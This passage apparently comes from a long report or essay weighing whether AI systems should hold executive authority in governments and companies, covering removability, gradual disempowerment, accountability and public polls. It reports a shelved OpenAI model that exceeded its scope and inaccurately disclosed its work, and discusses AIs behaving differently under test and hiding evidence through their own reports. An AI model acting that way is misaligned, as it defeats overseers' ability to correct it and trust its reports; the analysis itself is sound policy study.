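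Companies have an easier time, because shareholders mostly want the company to be worth more. But somebody still has to decide how much future profit is worth today. A factory that costs $100 million now and brings in $150 million in ten years is worth building if the company discounts future money at 3 per cent a year, because the $150 million is worth about $112 million today. At 6 per cent it is worth only about $84 million, so the company should not build the factory.

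A precise goal can also be the wrong one. A ministry might tell an AI to minimise serious injuries among babies born at a maternity unit. Closing the unit would reduce that number to zero, because births in ambulances and at a larger hospital would not count. A human minister would probably notice that the ministry didn't mean this, and so would a current language model. The greater danger is therefore a goal whose flaw isn't obvious to anyone.

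### Who controls an incorruptible AI

A company that wants a contract can't bribe an AI minister with a holiday home. This is an advantage over human officials, but several groups could still influence the AI's decisions without giving it anything.

| Who could steer the AI | How | In the maternity case |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | Trains it and later replaces it with a new version | The new version gives cost more weight than the old one did |
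| Whoever writes its instructions | Tells it what to aim for | An adviser adds "stay within the current budget" |
| Officials who supply its data | Choose what it sees | They leave out the ambulance log |
| Outsiders whose documents it reads | Write text designed to influence it | A hospital company submits a misleading study |

A corrupt company could bribe the engineer who maintains the AI instead of the official the AI replaced. The AI would carry out a dishonest instruction as consistently as an honest one.

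Suppose 100 officials each award ten contracts a year, and each official has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. On average, corrupt officials would award 50 of the 1,000 contracts. If one AI awards all 1,000 and somebody has a 5 per cent chance of gaining control of it each year, the average number awarded under that person's control is also 50 a year. But the harm would come all at once, with no corrupt contracts in 19 years out of 20 and up to 1,000 in the other. However, auditors would have only one system to inspect instead of 100 people, so they may be able to reduce the risk far below 5 per cent. The case for an incorruptible AI therefore depends on the auditors being independent of whoever controls it.

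Huxiu's article proposes that business schools and regulators train AI agents to serve as independent directors of listed companies and protect small shareholders. This would be better than letting a company instruct the AI meant to check on it, as Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund does with SKAI. But the regulators would then control the AI, and the same blind spot could affect every listed company.

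An AI might also fail to pursue the institution's goals even if nobody interferes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do more complex tasks without human help (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

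These would be serious faults in any chief executive, who must stay within the limits the board sets and tell it the truth. Advocates can fairly say that OpenAI found the problem before release, while most boards don't catch a dishonest executive that early. But OpenAI was trying to build a model that behaved well, and it had a large safety team and access to the model's training. A ministry that bought such a model would be far less able to find the fault.

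Human leaders, like AI systems, don't always pursue their institution's goals. Chief executives make acquisitions to run a bigger company, and ministers favour their own constituencies. People have had centuries to develop remedies for greed and ambition, such as disclosure rules, share-based pay and prison sentences. There are no comparable remedies yet for an AI that exceeds its authority for reasons that even its developer may not understand.

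### How authority becomes hard to take back

Advocates need to worry less about an AI's goals if people can remove it quickly. Suppose an AI would improve a ministry's results by 10 units a year for ten years if it pursued the right goals, but make them 150 units a year worse if it did not, and the chance of the bad case is 10 per cent. If the government would remove a bad AI after one year, the expected gain is

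0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75.

If removal took all ten years, the result would be

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60.

With these numbers, appointing the AI is worthwhile only if the government can remove a bad one within six years. A government would nearly always keep the legal power to do so, but using that power could become much harder over time.

Competition is one reason to give AI systems executive authority. Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in charge or delegate to an AI that reacts faster. The table shows each company's profit, with A's first.

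| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A delegates** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

Delegating earns A more whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both delegate and earn 7 instead of 10. If either stopped delegating alone, it would earn only 4. If both instead earned 12 when both delegated, competition would leave them better off. The pressure to delegate is much the same in either case, so the spread of AI executives would not by itself be evidence that they were doing good.

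Two of the argument's premises conflict, because the better an AI's decisions are, the more a company loses by removing it. A company that grows 3 per cent faster each year because of its AI is about a third larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Its board would need strong evidence of wrongdoing before removing the AI.

The people who could take over from the AI also become scarcer. The evidence that individuals lose skill when they work with AI is mixed, but a ministry also loses skill when experienced officials retire and nobody trains replacements. If a tenth of them leave each year, about a third remain after ten years and an eighth after twenty. A new minister who switched the AI off could then have no staff who had ever planned a hospital closure.

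Finally, people need to know that something has gone wrong. If the AI writes the reports that a board uses to judge it, a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate disclosures would hide the evidence for removing it. Altman has suggested that he could remain the public face of a mostly automated OpenAI, partly because workers may not accept an AI with the power to dismiss them. Stuff's article calls this a "human face" with an "AI brain". In such a company, shareholders angry about a decision might dismiss the human and leave the AI in place.

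### Gradual disempowerment

The same process could affect a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, without any hostile AI or sudden leap in AI ability. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), explains that institutions serve people partly because voters and customers can put pressure on them and partly because institutions need human work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to keep them fairly content. If AI replaces their work, that reason weakens, and people may also find it harder to push back with their votes and spending.

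Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's future. They base this on reasoning about incentives, because no society has yet replaced most human work. A single AI chief executive would not cause such a catastrophe, but the argument is relevant because every appointment could look sensible to the institution making it, so there would be no obvious moment to stop.

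*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control if the AI understands complicated problems better than they do, much as a good lawyer gives a client more control over a dispute. The essay also suggests that societies could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. An AI takeover or a coup may become apparent only when it is too late to stop, but a gradual process leaves time to respond.

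In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that loyal AI representatives might still fail to solve problems that require cooperation. If several small states were in an arms race and each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to stop, or they might compete to make the most convincing threats. The author is unsure which would happen, and says the disagreement depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable, a question on which nobody has good evidence yet.

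*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People could interrupt it, as some recent events suggest. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and the Milwaukee Sun reports that in September Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. But shelving one faulty model is much easier than removing an AI that is earning a company money, so these events are weak evidence that companies would take back authority they had already given to AI.

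### What the advocates' replies repair

Advocates can respond to these objections by asking for only partial authority. Each of the four most common proposals only partly answers them.

| Proposal | What it makes more plausible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The AI decides better, and "better" has a clear meaning | Several narrow mandates can add up to a broad one |
| Trial period | The AI decides better, and people can remove it | Rare failures may not appear during the trial |
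| Human veto | The AI pursues the institution's goals, and people can correct it | Nobody can veto an option the AI never proposes |
| Several independent models | The AI decides better, and it is harder to corrupt | The models may share an error |

A narrow mandate might let an AI decide where ambulances wait at night, within a fixed budget and with the aim of reducing average response times. The ministry could measure the results within weeks. But it would need to set the mandate's limits carefully. An AI that assigned doctors to night shifts, for example, could in practice close a maternity unit by never sending a doctor there, even if it had no power to close the unit.

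Trials work best if the AI's authority expires unless somebody renews it, because the decision then returns to people even if everyone forgets about the trial. The institution also has to keep enough experienced staff to take over, which reduces the savings. Skyfall AI, a start-up that plans to let an AI run a company, is staking $1 million on a small business, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026). Skyfall's owners can write off that money if the trial fails, but a ministry's trial could cause harm that can't be undone, such as an injury to a baby.

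A successful trial is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than it seems. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 30 failures in 10,000 decisions. The calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way after the trial, which may be wrong if it can tell when people are testing it.

A veto is useful only if the person using it can recognise a bad decision, and the experiments on over-reliance give reason to doubt that people can. It is most credible where the reviewer has independent information, as the child-protection staff in Allegheny County did. Review also slows the AI down, so a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to shorten it.

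Deciding by majority vote among several models makes mistakes and tampering less likely to determine the outcome. If three models each err in 10 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent, the majority errs in 2.8 per cent. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three, the majority errs in about 5.8 per cent. Models from different companies often give the same advice, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Using models from different developers would at least make it harder for one dishonest engineer to control the result.

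Three models could also vote on how much weight to give safety, access and cost, but their agreement would not make those weights right for the town. A parliament could instead set the weights itself and have the AI apply them to every maternity unit in the country. This is the most promising way to defend the claim that "better" can be specified, and it would make decisions more consistent. It would also leave an AI minister much less to decide, because the parliament would already have made the hardest choice.

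## Objections from accountability and consent

Even if an AI minister made the maternity closure decision as well as anyone could, the residents could still complain that they had nobody to hold to account and that the AI had no right to decide. Better decisions might mean fewer complaints, but they wouldn't resolve either of these.

### Holding an AI to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a minister who defends a decision in a video isn't accountable for it unless somebody can question her and she could face consequences for a bad answer.

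An AI could explain the closure to every resident individually, which no minister has time to do. The explanation might not give the real reasons, since language models readily write justifications for decisions they did not make. Ministers' explanations can have the same problem, as in Folau's case, where the minister signed reasons that his officials had written.

An AI's decision may be easier to check than a person's. If a minister says she closed a hospital unit because it had no doctor on many nights, a committee can't rerun her decision to test that. If an AI had made the decision, auditors could run a stored copy 100 times on the original file and 100 times on a version in which a doctor was always present. If it closed the unit in 97 of the original runs and 96 of the changed ones, the missing doctors can't have been the deciding reason. This test works only if somebody has kept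 the exact version of the model and all of its input. Asking the AI for its reasons is less reliable, because a sycophantic model may give the opposition one answer and the government another.

When a parliament judges a minister's decision, it also considers whether she took proper care, for example by meeting the residents affected. It could judge an AI's decision too, but much of the care behind that decision lies in how people chose the AI's data, tested the system and wrote its instructions, so parliament would soon be judging those people instead.

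The AI most clearly fails the requirement that an official can face consequences. A parliament could switch it off, but a program has no career or savings to lose. Advocates can reply that consequences are meant to prevent repeated mistakes, and that retraining might do this better than disgrace. But accountability has broader purposes, and Bovens assesses it by whether it gives citizens democratic control, prevents abuses of power and helps governments learn. Retraining helps with learning, but it also gives power to whoever does the retraining, and somebody then has to hold that person to account.

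### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. People traditionally hold its maker or operator responsible. According to Matthias, this is fair only if they could have predicted the machine's behaviour, and they can't if the machine learns. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

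An AI's unpredictable behaviour doesn't by itself make the people responsible for it blameless, so Matthias's argument is too quick. A farmer who puts an aggressive bull in a field with a public footpath can't predict whom it will charge, but is still to blame for putting it there. A government that gave an untested AI power over maternity units would likewise be responsible for that choice. Matthias's argument is stronger if the developer, the ministry and the auditors all took reasonable care and the AI still made a terrible decision of a kind that nobody had foreseen.

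People often find someone to blame anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas these operators absorbed the blame and so protected the technology and its makers.

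One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confusing situation to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

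The operators made mistakes in both accidents, and a few famous cases can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. A powerful inquiry can also hold more senior people to account, as the Robodebt commission did when it criticised ministers and senior officials. But Elish's work is a warning about the obvious way to fill Matthias's responsibility gap, which is to have a human minister sign whatever the AI decides. Parliament would then have somebody to question, but she might have had no real chance to change the decision. It is fair to hold her responsible only if she had the time, information and authority to refuse.

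### Paying without finding fault

The law can compensate victims without settling who was to blame. Under strict liability, whoever deploys the AI pays for the harm it causes even if they took every reasonable precaution.

Strict liability also gives the deployer a reason to be careful. Suppose a private hospital company uses an AI that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £50 million of harm, and extra checks costing £200,000 a year would halve that chance. The checks reduce the average harm by £250,000 a year, so they are worth buying. Under strict liability, the company saves that £250,000 on average, but it saves nothing if it has to pay only when someone proves it was at fault and nobody can.

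The incentive mostly disappears if the company has only £5 million, because it can't lose more than that. The checks would then save it an average of £25,000 a year, far less than they cost. Compulsory insurance would solve this if insurers charged careful companies less. But insurers set prices using past claims, and there are few for AI executives. Insurers also rely on their customers' accidents happening at different times, whereas one fault in a popular model could lead all the customers using it to claim at once.

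Strict liability works less well against governments. A ministry pays compensation with taxpayers' money, so the people who chose the AI may barely notice. Compensation also doesn't explain what went wrong. Robodebt's first settlement came before the commission revealed how much officials had known. And although a family can sue over an injured baby, a town usually can't sue over the loss of a service it valued.

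Advocates also point out that companies have legal duties without being human. But a fine changes a company's behaviour because its owners and managers are people who don't want to lose money, and a parliamentary committee can summon its chief executive. The comparison is a good argument for making companies answer for the AI systems they use, but not for removing the last person a committee could summon.

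### Whether knowing best gives a right to rule

Even if someone is accountable for the AI's decisions, residents can still ask why it gets to make them. The philosopher David Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan had a similar debate in 2006 about whether economists should have more political power than other citizens.

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund objects to the reasoning "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." He accepts, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. But being correct doesn't make anyone the boss, he argues, so the reasoning is missing a premise. He thinks expertise justifies power over people only if every reasonable person could accept the claim to expertise. Applied to an AI minister, the argument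 has four steps.

1. Closing the unit affects residents whether or not they agree.
2. Power of this kind needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept.
3. A reasonable person could doubt that the AI knows best.
4. So the AI's being right doesn't give it authority.

The third step is weaker where an AI has a good record on questions with known answers, such as diagnosis. But a resident can reasonably think the AI gives too little weight to the fifty-minute drive, and no such record could prove her wrong.

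Caplan disputes the second step in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), pointing out that majorities also boss people around. If a panel of economists stopped voters from imposing a tariff, it would be protecting consumers from the majority. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he adds that "because I know best" is a better justification than "because there are more of us", and suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

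Estlund replies in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that bosses can be legitimate if they can satisfactorily explain what makes them boss. His own case for democracy rests on more than numbers. He thinks democracy tends to make better decisions than chance would, and that equal votes don't require anyone to accept somebody else as a superior judge. Caplan could still say that a reasonable person might reject majority rule. Even if he is right, this only puts democracy in doubt as well, and doesn't show why a good record would give an AI authority.

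### Decisions that citizens can't follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher (2016) adapts Estlund's argument to government by algorithm, or algocracy. He worries that as public bodies rely more on algorithms, citizens have fewer opportunities to take part in decisions and less ability to understand them. This matters even when the algorithms are right, because a resident who can't follow the reasons for a closure can't argue against them.

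Most people can't follow the tax code either, and governments don't lose legitimacy because of it. But an accountant can explain the code to a taxpayer, and a lawyer can challenge how officials apply it. So it may be enough that someone on the citizen's side can understand the decision and contest it. Residents could use their own AI to help find errors in the minister's, but they would then depend on a second system they can't fully check, perhaps from the same developer.

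*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers an AI that would replace voting by working out what the public wants from people's own statements. Such a system could capture far more about people's views than a ballot does. The paper objects that legitimacy depends on informed consent, so the rules must be evident to everyone. Losing parties can watch officials count ballots but have no way to watch an AI weigh a million interviews. The AI could describe how it reached the result, but models sometimes invent things and adapt their answers to the question. The paper accepts that good outcomes also contribute to legitimacy.

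### Central banks and courts

Some philosophers judge an authority mainly by its results. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate for you if following it helps you do what you have reason to do better than relying on your own judgement would. This is why it makes sense for a pilot to obey air traffic control. If Raz is right, a sufficiently good AI could have legitimate authority without anyone's consent.

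Central banks and courts seem to support this view, because they hold great power and in many countries nobody elects them. In Britain, for example, many things other than elections limit that power.

| | Bank of England | Courts | AI health minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on its power | The government sets its inflation target | Judges decide only the cases that people bring | None beyond a minister's, unless parliament adds some |
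| Reasons | It publishes its minutes and votes | Judges publish their judgments | It could publish reasons, but they may not be the real ones |
| Who can challenge it | A parliamentary committee questions its governor | A higher court can overturn a judgment | Parliament and courts, if they can find out how it decided |
| How its power can end | Members serve fixed terms, and parliament can change its powers | Parliament can remove senior judges and change the law | Parliament can switch it off, which may get harder as people come to depend on it |

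A parliament might set up an independent central bank because it expects good results, but the bank's authority comes from the law that parliament passed. A private economist with a better forecasting record than the Bank of England still has no right to set interest rates.

Results also have to be visible. Inflation figures come out every month, and if inflation moves more than one percentage point away from the 2 per cent target, the governor has to write to the finance minister to explain why. No monthly figure could show whether closing a maternity unit was right. The comparison therefore supports giving an AI power over a narrow, measurable task that an elected body has defined, but it offers little support for appointing an AI minister. Even central banks have critics who say that raising interest rates hurts borrowers and helps savers, and that unelected officials shouldn't make that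 choice.

### Electing someone to obey an AI

Voters might supply the missing authority. Suppose a region runs its own hospitals, and a candidate for governor wins 55 per cent of the vote after promising to do whatever a particular AI system recommends.

This answers Estlund's question better than a good record would, because the voters knew her plan when they made her the boss. The 45 per cent who voted against her have no special complaint, since every election binds the losers. But people vote for a candidate, not for a single promise. If 25 of her 55 points came from people who voted for her because they disliked her opponent, only 30 per cent of voters wanted the AI. Other election promises have the same problem, but most concern one policy, while this one affects every decision she makes.

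Voters also need to know what they are agreeing to. The governor could have published the AI's answers to 200 past decisions before the election, and voters might have learned more from those than from most manifestos. But voters can't excuse her from the law. If it requires her to consider each case personally, as Australian law did in the visa cases, a court could overturn decisions that she merely copied from the AI.

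The governor's promise, like a member of parliament's promise to follow an avatar, probably has no legal force. American presidential electors are a rare exception. Many promise to vote for their party's candidate, and the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that states may punish those who break that promise. But an elector votes for someone the voters have already chosen, whereas the governor has promised to follow thousands of decisions that nobody has seen.

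A politician who has promised to follow an AI's recommendations does have a moral reason to keep her word, though surely not if the AI recommends closing a unit because of figures she knows are wrong. Once she allows that exception, she has to check every recommendation to see whether it applies, and the AI has become her adviser. If she allows no exceptions, she has volunteered to be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failures despite having little control over it. A more sensible promise would be to follow the AI unless she publishes her reasons for refusing, so that voters can see how often she refuses.

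An official could follow the AI's recommendation and still get the result she wants by choosing what to ask it. Asking whether to close a maternity unit may produce a different recommendation from asking how to make births in the region safer.

Suppose the developer updates the model one year into her four-year term, and the new version disagrees with the old one on 4 per cent of decisions. If she makes 500 decisions a year, the update will change about 60 of the remaining 1,500. A company that never stood for election will have altered what the voters chose, whereas politicians who change their minds can be asked to defend the change.

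Keeping the old version would respect the voters' choice, but the developer may withdraw it, and the new one may be better. The governor could run both on the past year's decisions, publish every disagreement and ask the regional assembly to approve the switch. The assembly should look at which decisions changed as well as how many, because even 4 per cent of decisions could include every hospital closure. If it rejects the new version and the old one is no longer available, the governor will have to make the decisions herself, so voters have good reason to care about her judgement.

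### Shareholders and workers

The objection from consent is weaker for private companies than for governments. Shareholders elect the directors, and those who dislike an AI chief executive can sell their shares. Even people who unknowingly own shares through a pension fund have more choice than residents, who would have to move to escape their government.

Workers can leave too, but leaving costs them much more. Someone who earns £30,000 a year and needs four months to find another job loses £10,000 in pay. Workers rarely choose their human bosses either, so lack of consent is a complaint about companies in general more than about AI.

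An AI boss could make it harder for workers to appeal decisions. A nurse who is late because the first bus arrives after her shift begins can ask a human manager to move her start time. If an AI sets shifts and handles complaints, she may have nobody else to ask. A company can avoid this by giving a named manager the power to overrule the AI.

The law can also give workers a say in who runs the company. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. People who live next to a chemical plant have no such vote and may not be able to afford to move. They rely on regulators and courts, so it matters most to them that a person at the company can be held accountable.

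### What the polls asked

Several surveys seem to show that many people would welcome AI in government. A press release from Spain's IE University, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, made one of the boldest claims. In the survey itself, *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), the university asked about giving only some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. In its newer survey, *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), it asked about bosses. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the results of an American poll run with the campaigning website StoppingSocialism.com. The newest figures come from the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, international online surveys by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project.

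| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2021 | People in European countries, with the US and China reported separately | Cut the number of parliamentarians and give the seats to an algorithm that would use your data to "maximise your interests"? | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| IE University, October 2025 | 3,010 adults in ten European countries | A human boss who sometimes makes mistakes, or a flawless AI boss? | 90.3% chose the human |
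| Rasmussen Reports, autumn 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters under 40 | If AI keeps improving, take power from most lawmakers and let an AI control most public policy? | 41% in favour, 49% against |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? | 36.6% agreed |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | The same survey | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them |

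The wording of poll questions matters a great deal. The 2021 question was written as if the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which is a main point of dispute, and it offered no "don't know" option. Support ranged from 31 per cent in Britain to 66 per cent in Spain, and reached 75 per cent in China. Rasmussen began its question by reminding people that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians.

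The two IE surveys asked about different things, an algorithm in parliament and an AI boss, so they don't show that Europeans changed their minds. In the 2025 survey, nine in ten people preferred a human boss who "sometimes makes mistakes" to a flawless AI. Most of them evidently want something from a boss besides correct decisions, though the wording may have made them think of small mistakes.

The Collective Intelligence Project's results show the same distinction more directly. At most about a tenth of the people who thought an AI would decide better than politicians chose to have one decide for them. Far more people, 49.7 per cent of all respondents, wanted an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided. When asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent still said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The respondents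 were internet users and 67 per cent were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population.

Sources differ on what a figure of 58 per cent from an earlier survey round measured, but it seems to be about trust. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports it as the share of people who thought AI could make better decisions than their local representatives. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* puts that share at 37 per cent, and uses 58 per cent for people who trust chatbots more than their representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. The newest result on better decisions, 36.6 per cent, is close to the earlier 37.

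Experiments also find that people would rather have AI help officials than replace them. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich, *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), in which people saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar divide in Britain and Japan. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), reading about the benefits of AI in routine government work increased people's trust in government but made them feel less in control. A government could therefore become more popular by using AI while its citizens felt they had less say.

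Even a large majority in a perfectly worded poll would not authorise an AI to govern. Respondents answer a question somebody else wrote, usually about an unnamed system, and nothing happens if they change their minds the next day. Before an election or a new law, opponents can campaign, and rules set in advance determine whose votes count and how a later vote can reverse the result. These rules give the losing side a reason to accept the outcome. People the pollsters never contacted have no such reason to accept a survey's result. A parliament could still give an AI limited powers when polls show opposition, as it can pass any unpopular law, but its members would have to defend that choice at the next election.
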